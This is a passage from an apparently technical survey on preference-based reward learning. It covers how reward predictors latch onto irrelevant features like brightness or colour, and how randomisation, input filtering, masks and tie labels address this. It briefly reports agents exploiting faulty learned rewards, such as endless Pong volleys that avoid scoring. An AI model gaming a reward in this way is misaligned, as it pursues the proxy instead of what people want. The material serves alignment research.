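Swapping the colours revealed that the predictors relied on colour, which they had learned to do because the larger cube in each task's training data always had the same colour. Someone who controls the environment can prevent this in two ways. Freezing gives every cube the same colour, so colour cannot help to predict a choice. Randomising assigns each cube's colour by coin toss, so colour still varies but is no longer correlated with size.

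### Two changes to the same clips

In the earlier example of overtaking in Enduro, x is the number of cars passed and z is brightness. Every bright clip showed two cars passed, and every dark clip showed none. The table gives the share of each kind of clip before and after each change.

| Clip | x | z | Original | Frozen in daylight | Randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, two cars passed | 2 | 4 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
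| Dark, no cars passed | 0 | 0 | 50% | none | 25% |
| Bright, no cars passed | 0 | 4 | none | 50% | 25% |
| Dark, two cars passed | 2 | 0 | none | none | 25% |

Freezing brightness at daylight leaves the comparisons with no information about whether people care about it. In the linear model, an L2 penalty then drives its weight v to zero. This is correct because people don't care about brightness, but the penalty would do the same if they did. A neural network could still learn the earlier formula 5·max(0, x + z − 4), which fits every daylight clip but gives no reward for passing two cars in the dark.

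Randomising the lighting supplies the two missing kinds of clip: idle cars in daylight and cars being passed in the dark. Suppose the predictor has the faulty weights w = 1 and v = 2. It scores an idle car in daylight at 8 and two cars passed in the dark at 2, which gives the idle clip a 99.8% probability of being preferred. When the person prefers the dark clip, the loss is about 6, and the correction raises w and lowers v. If both clips show two cars passed but only one is bright, the person marks a tie, and only a smaller v can bring the two scores together. The max formula also fails, because it gives both dark clips a score of zero.

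Randomising brightness can also remove an error that more data would not. When people chose the better clip 90% of the time, however much better it was, and that clip was always one unit brighter, the predictor gave all its weight to brightness. If brightness is random, the preferred clip is the brighter one only half the time. The two averages that gave brightness its weight, v, in the equations of Moya and colleagues are then both zero, so v is zero too.

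This requires brightness to be unrelated to the driving and to the person's mistakes. Even if each game starts in random weather, an agent that drives worse in the dark will still produce dark clips with fewer cars passed. A simulator can break this link by drawing the same drive twice, once bright and once dark. *Segment to Focus* (2026), a paper on models that infer actions from video, does this in simulated control tasks with plain and video backgrounds. The behaviour is identical in both versions because the expert policies act on joint positions and similar data instead of images.

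Varying the training environment requires more data and makes the perceptual task harder. A set of 1,300 comparisons contains 2,600 clips, so spreading them over six kinds of weather leaves only about 430 clips for each.

### Where the variation has to reach

Randomisation has to cover the pairs of clips that people compare, the data that train the predictor and the episodes that train the policy. In the 2017 training loop, a single change to the game affects all three, because the clips come from the policy's own play. If the predictor is frozen, each has to be randomised separately.

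If an experimenter freezes a predictor trained on the original clips and randomises the weather only while the policy trains, the predictor keeps its errors. If it has learned the earlier formula −x + 1.5·x·z, which penalises overtaking in the dark, the policy still learns to stop overtaking at night. Randomising can even make matters worse by exposing the policy to scenes, such as bright snow, in which the predictor's output is arbitrary.

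The predictor can train on more varied clips than people see. A person could compare two clips in clear daylight, and a program could then redraw each clip in random weather and keep the label. One judgement would train the predictor on many appearances, and difficulty seeing cars at night would not affect the labels. Rahtz suggested investigating a similar idea for Enduro, randomly changing the colours of the frames.

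But a label given to a daylight clip may be wrong for another scene. If people want the car to slow down on ice, a daylight clip that is redrawn with ice but keeps its original label teaches the predictor that they don't. People therefore need to see some of the varied clips, at least to check that the feature is irrelevant.

Varying the training environment for the reward predictor but not for the policy causes a different failure. A policy trained only in daylight may be unable to find the road at night, even if the predictor works in all conditions.

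### Agents trained on one appearance

In most Atari games, a character has the same colours every time the game is played. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) used the HackAtari suite to test agents on recoloured or simplified versions of 17 games. The agents had trained only on the originals, and most had trained for 200 million frames. The researchers also had 128 people play 15 of the games, first in the original version and then in an altered one.

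The table shows average scores for people and for two common learning algorithms, PPO and IMPALA.

| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, altered | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, altered | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 391 | 4 | 303 | 76 | 8 | 10 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 | 8 | 33 | 35 | 18 | 36 |
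| Kangaroo, enemies removed | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 | 460 | 2,431 |

Changing the player's colour reduced a nearly perfect Boxing agent to a draw. But turning all the blocks in Breakout red did not hurt PPO's score, which was 413 compared with 391 with the original colours, so it is hard to guess in advance which colours a network depends on. Agents that received lists or masks of objects instead of the full image were mostly unaffected by new colours but often failed when the rules changed.

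People improved on 13 of the 15 games. Everyone played the altered version last, so practice may explain part of the gain, but it can hardly explain the fivefold increase in Kangaroo.

These results are strong evidence of the limits of training on one appearance, but all the agents learned from the game's own score, and Enduro was not among the games. The study did not test reward predictors, but a reward predictor for Atari is a similar kind of network and receives similar images, so it could plausibly fail in the same way.

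### Training with varied backgrounds

The recoloured games show what happens without variation in training. In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) also tested agents trained with variation. They added random object colours, camera positions and video backgrounds to six simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole and making a two-legged figure walk. They kept the physics and the reward the same.

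When agents had trained without distractions, background distractions lowered their scores the most. Blending a video into the plain background at less than 10% strength halved the scores of the best methods. Training with video backgrounds helped. As the number of training videos grew, agents did worse on those videos, while their scores on 30 unseen videos rose and then levelled off. Training with random colours made little difference.

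Combining the three distractions lowered scores more than their separate effects would suggest. In the easier version of the test, where settings stayed fixed during each episode, one method kept 88% of its normal score with camera changes alone, 92% with colour changes alone and 60% with backgrounds alone. With all three, it kept 39%, compared with about 48% if the effects were independent. All agents trained for 500,000 steps, so these figures don't show whether longer training would close the gap.

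Random variation can also help on tasks without distractions. Cropping the images at random positions during training raised the average score of SAC, a standard algorithm, from 265 to 836 on the original tasks.

Later methods cope better with visual distractions. On unseen video backgrounds, *Dream to Generalize* (2025) reports better scores than all its competitors in the harder of two settings and on four of six tasks in the easier one. *TaskSense* (2026) matches DreamerV3, a leading algorithm that learns a model of its environment, on the original control tasks and is more robust on the distracting ones. The range of tests has also grown, and *VIGOR* (2026) includes seven types of visual change.

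Smoothly moving backgrounds are still difficult to handle. *StarWM* (2026) points out that some methods select whatever persists from one frame to the next, which includes a smooth background video as well as the robot. Enduro's scenery, which changes on a fixed schedule, might cause the same problem.

In all these experiments, the agent received the true reward against every background, which matters especially for methods that use the reward to decide what to ignore. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a network to compress what the agent has seen into a small set of numbers. These numbers must be enough to predict the reward and the next set of numbers, but they need not reproduce the image. The network can therefore discard details that affect neither prediction, such as the leaves on a roadside tree. The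 method achieved the highest average score on the Distracting Control Suite among those compared.

With a faulty reward predictor, the same procedure would preserve the fault. If predicted reward depends on brightness, the compressed description has to include brightness to predict that reward. The policy can therefore become robust to every other irrelevant feature while still depending on brightness.

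### Varied scenes and learned rewards

The cube experiments in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* provide more direct evidence. The larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, so training on all four tasks included both pairings of size and colour. The table compares a predictor trained on all four tasks with predictors each trained on a single task, using their accuracy after the colour swap. All the predictors learned from images.

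| Task | Trained on one task | Trained on all four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 16.7% | 53.3% |
| Push | 61.0% | 86.7% |
| Place | 46.0% | 83.3% |
| Pull | 5.3% | 58.7% |

Accuracy rose in every task, but in two it was still not far above guessing. One likely reason is that colour remained fixed within each task and the predictor received a description of the task, so it could still learn to favour red when picking up and blue when pushing. Assigning colours at random within each task would have ruled this out. The shared predictor also trained on comparisons from four tasks instead of one, so the varied colours may not account for all of the improvement.

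Training a predictor on two tasks with opposite colours, picking up and pushing, did not solve the problem. It still scored 16.7% on picking up after the swap, as before, and 67.3% on pushing.

In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) started with only ten labelled pairs of clips, all with the same appearance, and gave the unlabelled clips new lighting, textures or video backgrounds. A network pretrained on videos of everyday human activity measured how similar the unlabelled clips were to the labelled ones, and a program used these similarities to label thousands more pairs.

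Policies trained with the resulting rewards opened a simulated door or drawer in 73.6% to 81.6% of attempts on average, depending on the type of change, compared with 77.6% without any change. But the reward predictor and the policy received positions and other numbers instead of images, so the result shows only that the automatic labelling still worked with new scenery. Unlike the cube colours, the scenery was also not paired with good or bad behaviour.

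### Does editing the environment evade the problem?

Removing the weather from Enduro makes the game easier, and a good result on the easier game may not carry over to the original. The experimenter also has to know that the weather is the problem. In a new task, finding the irrelevant feature may be the hardest part, and a method that works only after a person has found and removed the feature does not solve that part.

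Simplified tests can even lead researchers to choose the wrong method. On the original control tasks, Stone and colleagues found little difference between two families of algorithms, whose best versions averaged 836 and 820. With mild distractions that stayed fixed during each episode, the same two versions scored 182 and 317 respectively.

The usual reply is that editing the environment isolates the question under study. If the question is whether a person can teach an agent to drive level with traffic, a failure in changing weather is hard to interpret, because perception, the reward predictor or the policy could be at fault. Rahtz's time limit removed one of these complications. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly modifies Pong by adding a second ball that earns points in one version and nothing in another. Trained agents then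 face trials in which they can reach only one ball, and swapping the balls' colours tests whether their choice depends on colour.

Delfosse and colleagues give a further reason to prefer simple edits. An agent may fail on a harder version of a game because of the added difficulty, but if it fails on a version that people find easier, it has probably relied on some regularity of the original game.

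The reply is convincing when the edit is used to diagnose a failure, but it does not justify treating the edited task as a substitute for the original. An agent that trains in an edited game and then succeeds in the full game has passed a demanding test. If the experimenter edits the game for both training and testing, as in the shortened Enduro, success is evidence only about the edited game.

### Weather and time outside a simulator

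Stone and colleagues distinguish domain randomisation from distraction. Domain randomisation is part of the solution, because a researcher deliberately varies a simulator and can generate as much variation as needed. Distractions, such as changing sunlight or snow on a road, are part of the problem, because the agent can neither control them nor obtain more examples of them, yet must still cope with them when its performance matters.

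Operators can hold weather and light constant outdoors only by restricting when the machine works. For example, they could run a delivery robot only in dry daylight and collect all comparisons under those conditions. The robot would then need a reliable way to detect that rain has started, and the reward predictor's output in the rain would remain untested.

The operator can break the correlation between weather and behaviour by randomising the robot's behaviour. Each morning, a coin toss could decide whether the robot runs its best policy or a deliberately worse one. Over enough days, good and bad driving would occur about equally often in sun and rain. This takes time and requires some bad driving, which may be unacceptable near people. It also can't cover weather that never occurs during the trial.

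A simulator can supply the missing weather, but for ice it must change how the wheels grip as well as the image. Real scenery can help with appearance. Freed and colleagues placed simulated robot arms in scans of real rooms, where their method did about as well as a version of DreamerV3 with more than three times as many learned parameters. Luu and colleagues used five human labels to train a real arm to lift a banana, and it succeeded in eight of ten attempts. However, they tested changes in lighting and background in simulation, not on the real arm.

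Elapsed time is harder to randomise than weather because a robot has to pass through the early steps to reach the later ones. Fixed-length episodes remove the incentive to survive for longer, but clips from late in a run still tend to look better. A simulator can start some episodes with the robot already at full speed and others from a standstill after a random delay, so that elapsed time no longer indicates its speed. A real robot has to accelerate first, but if the task has no real deadline, its operator can start the clock at a random value in each episode to weaken the link between the displayed time and the robot's speed.

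## Filtering what the predictor sees

A robot's operator could hide its clock from the reward predictor instead of randomising it. Filtering the input leaves the environment unchanged and requires no extra comparisons. In the two-weight model of Enduro, deleting brightness from the input leaves only r̂ = w·x. Training then finds the correct weight, w = 5, even if every good clip is bright and every bad one is dark. The hard part is knowing what to delete, because deleting a relevant feature can do more damage than keeping an irrelevant one.

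### Blanking parts of the screen

Christiano and colleagues filtered their Atari images by hand, painting black rectangles over parts of them. They explained that they hid the score because it would have revealed the reward, but not why they hid BeamRider's enemy ship count and Enduro's speedometer. Those two displays probably offered similar shortcuts. BeamRider's count falls as the player shoots enemy ships, and the contractors had been told to favour shooting them. In Enduro, a fast car usually overtakes others.

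A shortcut such as the score differs from an irrelevant feature such as the weather. The score rises when the player does something that earns points, so a predictor that relies on it will usually be right in any scene. Snow is unrelated to overtaking unless the two happen to occur together in the clips. Blanking the score therefore makes the predictor's problem harder, while removing the weather would make it easier. The harder problem is the more useful test because people need reward predictors for tasks that have no score on the screen.

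A black rectangle also works only for something that stays in one place. Enduro's weather changes the colours of the sky, the road and the cars, so a rectangle large enough to hide these changes would also hide the race.

### Torques that people cannot see

In the simulated robotics tasks, the standard reward functions subtract a penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty from the true reward because a person watching a clip can't see torques directly, and keeping it would have meant scoring agents on something the judges couldn't assess. For example, if two clips show an arm reaching its target equally fast but one arm uses more torque, the standard reward is higher for the other clip, while the person marks a tie.

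Removing the torque penalty changed the true reward but not the predictor's input, which still included the robot's actions, and these set the torques. Torque was now irrelevant to the true reward, but the predictor could still use it. If the better-looking clips also happened to involve less torque, the predictor could learn to penalise torque anyway. The drone's predictor had the same weakness, since it received rotation rates that its judge could not perceive.

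### Subtracting one frame from the next

In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz describes an automatic way to remove a background. He used the difference between successive frames as input, and training went much better. Subtraction sets every unchanging pixel to zero, while a moving object leaves non-zero values where it was and where it is now.

Rahtz did not understand why subtracting the background made such a large difference in such a simple environment. He eventually found that he had forgotten to normalise the observations (rescale them to a standard range) before training the reward predictor on them. Subtraction had hidden the mistake by removing the background's large constant values. Someone who saw only the improvement could easily have concluded that the background had been misleading the predictor. An improvement from a filter is therefore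 weak evidence that an irrelevant feature caused the original failure.

In Enduro, subtracting one frame from another would remove an unchanging sky but leave some information about the weather, because a moving car that contrasts more with the road by day than at night would produce larger differences by day. Subtraction would also nearly erase a car that stays exactly level with the agent's car, since it hardly moves on the screen. The level-driving predictor needs that car most, and without it, perfect level driving would look much like driving on an empty road.

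### Networks that drop noisy inputs

Researchers can let training decide which inputs to keep instead of choosing a filter by hand. Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2024) present one such method, R2N (Robust-to-Noise), in *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*. They tested it on five simulated control tasks with random numbers added to the observation. In Cheetah-run, where a two-legged robot should run fast, the observation grew from 17 numbers to 171, and the agent was not told which ones were real.

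R2N changes the first layer of the reward predictor in four steps:

1. Before training, it removes a random 80% of the connections between the inputs and the first hidden layer.
2. It trains the remaining connections on comparisons with the usual loss.
3. After every 100 updates, it removes the 20% of the remaining connections whose weights are closest to zero.
4. It adds the same number of new connections where a change in weight would reduce the loss fastest, and training continues.

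The reward predictor learns only from the comparisons, which in these experiments came from a program that used the true reward. Training doesn't consistently increase the weights on a random input, so its connections tend to stay weak and disappear. In Cheetah-run, the predictor ended up with far more connections per relevant feature than per noise feature.

Muslimani and colleagues added R2N to PEBBLE, which succeeded the 2017 method and lets the agent explore before it receives any comparisons. They applied the same kind of filter to the policy and to the network that estimates future reward. Over 14 runs with 1,000 comparisons each, the average final score in Cheetah-run rose from 238 to 405. It also rose in the other four tasks, from 6 to 128 in Humanoid-stand and by between 9% and 67% in the rest.

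Adding more comparisons did not make up for the lack of a filter. In a separate set of five runs on Cheetah-run, PEBBLE scored 277 with 10,000 comparisons, while R2N scored 373 with only 100. But R2N recovered little more than a quarter of the performance lost to the noise, since PEBBLE scored 765 with 1,000 comparisons and no added noise.

Filtering the reward predictor alone accounted for less than half of the gain. The table shows average final scores on Cheetah-run from five runs with 1,000 comparisons.

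| Networks with a filtered input layer | Final score |
|---|---|
| None | 238 |
| Reward predictor only | 265 |
| Policy and future-reward network only | 327 |
| All of them | 385 |

The first two scores have standard errors above 20 points, so the gain of 27 from filtering only the reward predictor could be due to chance. When the policy already has a filter, filtering the predictor as well adds 58 points, which is a clearer gain.

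It is also uncertain how much the method depends on finding the relevant inputs. Muslimani and colleagues tested a version that kept its initial random connections throughout training. It scored 377 on Cheetah-run, almost as much as the full method, although it learned more slowly. Its final score was clearly worse only in Humanoid-stand, at 81 compared with the full method's 155. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come simply from having fewer connections.

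R2N did worse when the added numbers resembled real features. The researchers recorded the values that each real feature took while a trained agent was running, then drew the noise from those values. With 4,000 comparisons, R2N's score on Cheetah-run fell from 434 to 220. It still beat PEBBLE, which scored 94, but on Walker-walk it no longer had an advantage.

Even this noise was easier to filter out than weather would be, because it was unrelated to the robot's behaviour. In the two-weight example, where every good clip is bright, training can produce w = 1 for overtaking and v = 2 for brightness. A rule that removes the weakest connection would delete the overtaking weight. Training could then fit the same comparisons with v = 2.5, so nothing in the data would restore it. R2N also assumes that each input is always relevant or always noise, which is not true of the pixels in a game. Muslimani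 and colleagues leave tests with pixels and human judges to future work.

### Representations that predict the next state

A filter can also learn from the much larger amount of behaviour that nobody has compared. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2023), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues trained part of the reward predictor to predict what happens next. They argue that people judge the outcomes of actions, so a predictor should benefit from information about which actions lead to similar outcomes.

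The REED method first converts the current state and action into a *representation*, a list of numbers computed by a neural network. A simple function then uses this list to predict the representation of the next state. Every step the policy has taken can serve as a training example for this prediction, without a human label. A single linear layer, trained on human comparisons, converts the representation into a reward.

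Metcalf and colleagues tested two ways to train the prediction. The *distillation* version matches the predicted representation as closely as possible to the actual one. The *contrastive* version learns to pick the true next state from a set of candidates. The table shows results with only 50 comparisons, again labelled by a program. The percentages compare each policy's reward over the course of training with that of a policy trained on the true reward.

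| Task | PEBBLE | With distillation | With contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 21% | 66% | 62% |
| Quadruped-walk | 38% | 65% | 31% |
| Cheetah-run | 35% | 63% | 70% |

With 500 comparisons, PEBBLE alone reached 74%, 56% and 86% on the same tasks. According to the paper's summary, REED performs as well with 50 labels as existing methods do with 500. The averages support this for Quadruped-walk with distillation, but REED with 50 labels scored somewhat lower on the other two tasks. Results also varied widely across the ten runs.

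The benefit seems to come from predicting what happens next rather than from just any additional training task. When the researchers instead trained the network to cope with altered images, performance on the image version of Walker-walk with 50 comparisons was 5.6%, about the same as PEBBLE's 5.5%.

The distillation version failed on two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a target. When the input was a list of numbers, successive observations were so similar that the network could satisfy its training objective by giving every state the same representation. The reward predictor then could not distinguish good behaviour from bad. The contrastive version avoided this collapse, but its gains were smaller than on the walking and running tasks. With 10,000 comparisons, it did no better than PEBBLE at pressing the button.

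### Would the representation keep the weather?

Enduro's weather is irrelevant to the reward but easy to predict, because snow in one frame usually means snow in the next. The main REED experiments added no irrelevant features, so we can only infer their effect from the training objective.

Contrastive training encourages the network to encode the weather, because weather usually persists from one frame to the next. Suppose the network must pick the true next frame from 120 candidates spread evenly over six kinds of weather. If it encodes only that the current frame shows snow, it can rule out the 100 candidates without snow. Guessing evenly among the remaining 20 lowers its average loss from ln 120 (about 4.8) to ln 20 (about 3.0). Random noise of the kind that Muslimani and colleagues added gives no such advantage, because its current value doesn't help predict the next one. A representation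 trained this way should therefore discard flickering noise more readily than weather.

Distillation is closer to neutral about irrelevant features such as the weather. The network compares two of its own representations rather than two images, so it faces no penalty for leaving the weather out of both. It also faces little penalty for keeping the weather, which rarely changes from one step to the next. Which features remain may depend on the network's starting weights and on the human comparisons.

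The weather can stay in the representation without affecting the reward, because the final layer could give it zero weight. But that layer learns from comparisons, so it has the same problem as the two-weight model when good driving and daylight always occur together. Pretraining may help by making the cars' positions easier to extract, but it may also make the weather easier to extract.

An alternative is to keep only the features the agent can influence. That would remove Enduro's weather, but it would also remove the traffic light from a driving task. If the task is to drive level with other cars, it might remove their speeds, which the agent has to match.

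### Masks from a language model

A task description can provide information that comparisons and prediction cannot. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to select the inputs that matter. In this work, a robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The reward function receives an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and 19 numbers that describe the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the positions of its surroundings.

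The language model GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of the inputs and returns a *mask*, a list that marks each input as relevant or irrelevant. A *hard mask* sets the irrelevant inputs to zero. The method that Hwang and colleagues propose uses a *soft mask*, which keeps all the inputs but adds a penalty if the reward responds to an irrelevant one:

total loss = loss on the training data + λ · Σ |r̂(s with input j changed) − r̂(s)|.

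The sum covers every input j that the mask marks as irrelevant, at every state s in the data. Each change adds a random number between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-weight model, changing brightness by an average of 0.5 changes the predicted reward by an average of 1 if v = 2, and doesn't change it if v = 0. The weights w = 1 and v = 2 fit the comparisons as well as the correct weights, w = 5 and v = 0, but the penalty is lower for the correct ones.

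Hwang and colleagues fitted their reward function to demonstrations, not comparisons. But their penalty depends only on the reward function, so one could add it to the Bradley-Terry loss too. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* instead uses people's stated reasons to determine which features are relevant.

In simulation, a method that received the instruction but no mask needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to rank pairs of movements equally well. Hard masks worked well when they were correct but poorly when the language model generated them, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, probably because the generated masks deleted inputs that mattered. A soft mask can still work despite such an error, since strong evidence in the demonstrations can outweigh the penalty.

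Mistakes were common when instructions were vague, such as "Stay away" without saying from what. To clarify such an instruction, GPT-5 compared the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and inferred what the person was avoiding. It produced the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. In the table, precision is the share of inputs marked relevant that were in fact relevant, and recall is the share of relevant inputs that the mask kept.

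| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Vague, then clarified | 70.5% | 88.2% |
| Clear | 78.9% | 100% |

With clear instructions, the masks kept every relevant input but also let some irrelevant ones through. When a vague instruction was clarified, the masks removed many irrelevant inputs, although recall fell slightly.

A mask can also follow the instruction accurately and still omit something the person wants. "Stay away from the laptop" doesn't mention keeping the mug upright, so a mask based on it would discourage the reward from depending on the mug's orientation. The simulated people in the experiment were indifferent to anything outside their instruction, but someone whose mug contains hot coffee probably cares whether it stays upright.

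The real-robot experiments used 1,200 demonstrations from two experts. When the learned reward chose the best movement from a fixed set, the loss in true reward was 44.8% smaller with the language model's soft masks than without masks. But choosing from existing movements does not test what happens when a policy searches for new ones, as one did in Reacher, where the arm learned to spin. The penalty changes each input by at most 1, so it may not detect the reward's response to much larger changes. A mask also needs separate inputs to label, so it would work with a list of cars and their positions but not directly with Enduro's pixels.

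### When the filter removes too much

Tien and colleagues measured the harm from hiding relevant features in the Feeding task. The true reward depends partly on what happens to the food, including how much reaches the mouth and how much falls on the floor. They trained one predictor that received all the relevant features and another that could not observe the food. They also used the true reward to train a policy that could not observe the food.

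| Source of the policy's reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Predictor with all relevant features | 97.3% |
| Predictor with a limited view | 4.0% |
| True reward, with the policy's view limited | 99.0% |

The full-view result is far above the 60.3% in the main Feeding experiment, so the figures from this test are best compared only with each other. The gap between them is large enough to leave little doubt that limiting the predictor's view did harm. With the limited predictor, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

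The policy trained on the true reward could feed the person without seeing the food. Its rewards still depended on where the food went, so it could learn by trial and error to carry the spoon without spilling. The limited predictor did not observe the food, so it could not lower the reward for a spill.

Hiding the food also made the predictor rely more on irrelevant features. Tien and colleagues found that it gave more weight to a joint angle and two components of the action, none of which affects the true reward, according to the paper. It also gave more weight to one component of the spoon's distance from the mouth. Training fits the predictor to people's choices using whatever inputs remain. In the two-weight model, hiding the number of cars passed would leave brightness as the only input for predicting those choices.

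Researchers who knew the true reward could see this failure before policy training, unlike the one in Reacher. On the training behaviour, the limited predictor's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.684 (a correlation of about 0.06), compared with 0.165 for the full predictor (a correlation of about 0.95).

The policy and the predictor may need different filters. Removing the eight irrelevant inputs from Reacher's predictor helped greatly, although the policy may need some of them to steer the arm. In Feeding, only the predictor needed the food measurements.

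In the 2017 Atari experiments, the policy and the reward predictor received the same blanked images. In the Enduro task of driving alongside other cars, neither network could use the speedometer, which might have remained readable when snow or darkness changed the view of the road. Its absence may have contributed to the agent's confusion when the background changed, but Christiano and colleagues did not report a run with the speedometer visible for comparison.

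## Collecting comparisons that separate relevant from irrelevant features

Well-chosen comparisons can train the reward predictor to ignore an irrelevant feature without filtering it out of the input. In Enduro, for example, someone can compare two clips with equally good overtaking, one by day and one at night, and mark them as a tie.

### What one tie can do

Every good clip used to train the two-weight model r̂ = w·x + v·z was bright. Training gave overtaking (x) a weight of w = 1 and brightness (z) a weight of v = 2, although the correct weights, w = 5 and v = 0, fit the comparisons equally well.

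Now add one pair in which both clips show two cars passed but only one is bright. The predictor gives the bright clip 10 points and the dark clip 2, so its probability P that the person prefers the bright clip is 0.9997. The person marks a tie, which sets both labels to one half:

loss = −½·log P − ½·log(1 − P) = 4.0.

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight:

∂loss/∂w = (P − ½)·Δx = 0.4997 × 0 = 0

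∂loss/∂v = (P − ½)·Δz = 0.4997 × 4 = 2.0.

Training moves each weight against its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, v falls from 2 to 1.8 and w stays the same. The tie's gradient for v is zero only when P is one half, which requires v = 0. The original comparisons still fit best when 2w + 4v = 10, so w = 5 and v = 0 are the only weights that best fit both kinds of pair. Even thousands of correlated pairs do not cancel the tie's effect, because these weights fit them just as well as the faulty weights do.

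A clear preference can initially produce a larger gradient than a tie. If the person prefers two overtakes in the dark to an idle car in daylight, the gradient for v is 4.0, and the same pair also raises w. But the gradient shrinks once the predictor scores the dark clip well above the other. With w = 3.75 and v = 0.625, the predictor gives the dark clip a 99.3% chance of winning, although brightness still has some weight. The preference shows only that overtaking matters more than brightness, so it can't establish, as the tie does, that brightness doesn't matter at all.

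A neural network needs more than one tie, and the ties have to cover several levels of driving. The earlier formula −x + 1.5·x·z, which penalises overtaking at night, gives 10 and −2 to the two clips in the example, so the tie reveals the error. If both clips showed an idle car, the formula would give zero to each and the tie would not reveal it.

Christiano and colleagues used a loss function that assumes a 10% chance of a random answer. This would weaken the correction, because the loss function treats a very surprising answer as probably random. In the example, it reduces the gradient for v from 2.0 to about 0.011. If v were only 0.5, the gradient would keep nearly two thirds of its normal size. Ties are therefore most useful early, before the predictor becomes confident in the error.

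The instructions for the judges matter too. The 2017 contractors were told to click "tie" if both clips looked about the same, but a day clip and a night clip look very different even when the driving is equally good. A contractor might then click "can't tell", which discards the pair, or choose at random. On average, random choices have the same effect as ties, but a single choice of the bright clip would leave the error in place.

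### Labels from the start of training only

Useful pairs can only come from recorded behaviour. Christiano and colleagues tested how much this matters by collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout, with a program supplying the labels. The resulting predictors did poorly, and in Pong they sometimes produced agents that avoided losing points but did not try to score. These agents played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots.

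The researchers think this happens because the policy's behaviour changes during training, so a predictor trained only on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, an untrained agent misses the ball often and rarely scores. Suppose the predictor therefore learns to give −3 for a lost point and 0 for everything else. An endless volley then earns the highest possible reward. The training data are too narrow, as they are when every good clip is bright, although here the predictor has not learned to value anything irrelevant.

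Later comparisons can correct this. If the predictor assigns a reward of 0 to both a volley and a scored point, it gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. When the judge chooses the scored point, training raises the predicted reward for scoring. Ibarz and colleagues compare this process to adversarial training, in which a network trains on examples designed to fool it. They still saw temporary drops in game score while the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy.

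This process works best when the predictor overrates some behaviour, because the policy then produces more of it for people to judge. It can fail when the predictor underrates a behaviour, such as overtaking at night, because the policy then produces little of it. People can correct the error only if the agent occasionally overtakes at night through random exploration.

The 3,000-label limit on Atari gave new judgements more weight. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the system had dropped the first 2,500, including all 500 from random play, and a batch of 100 new labels made up 3.3% of the training data, compared with 1.8% without the limit. But the system could also drop a rare and decisive tie, after which the old correlation could return. The level-driving agent in Enduro had only about 1,300 labels, so it never reached the limit. Ibarz and colleagues kept every label, but neither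 team reported directly comparing the two approaches.

### Choosing pairs on which predictors disagree

To choose which pairs of clips to show people, Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed. Each of their three predictors estimated which clip in a pair a person would prefer, and the researchers kept the pairs for which the estimates varied most.

The table shows how this could reveal the weather error. All three predictors satisfy 2w + 4v = 10, so they fit the original comparisons equally well. Each entry is the predicted probability that the person prefers the clip named first.

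| Pair | w = 5, v = 0 | w = 3, v = 1 | w = 1, v = 2 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars passed by day, or none at night | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Two cars passed at night, or none by day | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Two cars passed by day, or two at night | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The method would select the second pair, which helps greatly to separate overtaking from brightness. But if all three predictors had learned w = 1 and v = 2, the variance would be zero in every row. The pairs that could correct the error would then rank no higher than the familiar ones, and below any pair with even a trivial disagreement. Random selection would occasionally find those pairs.

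The predictors could plausibly share errors because each trains on a random sample of the same comparisons. If good clips are bright in all the data, they are bright in every sample, and the same L2 penalty favours the same weights. Different starting weights produce some variety, but networks tend to rely on large, easily extracted features, so all three predictors could still use the background.

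In practice, selecting by disagreement brought little benefit. Christiano and colleagues found that it performed worse than random selection on some tasks. They call it a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random selection and went back to it, partly because the ensemble slowed the predictor's updates. Neither paper establishes why selecting by disagreement can worsen performance. Perhaps it favours strange or ambiguous clips, which people judge less reliably and from which the predictor learns little about ordinary behaviour.

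### Ranking whole runs

An experimenter limited to recorded behaviour can still choose which parts of it to ask people to compare. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces Confusing Minigrid, a benchmark for this situation. It has six tasks in a small grid world, each with a misleading correlation in the recorded data.

In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples while the agent moves and becomes calm when it stops. Successful agents stop at the goal, so calm water predicts success, although the agent could calm the water by standing still anywhere. In the other three tasks, the irrelevant feature is position or colour. In Fetch, for example, the agent must pick up a key, and most keys are yellow in training but may be any colour in the test.

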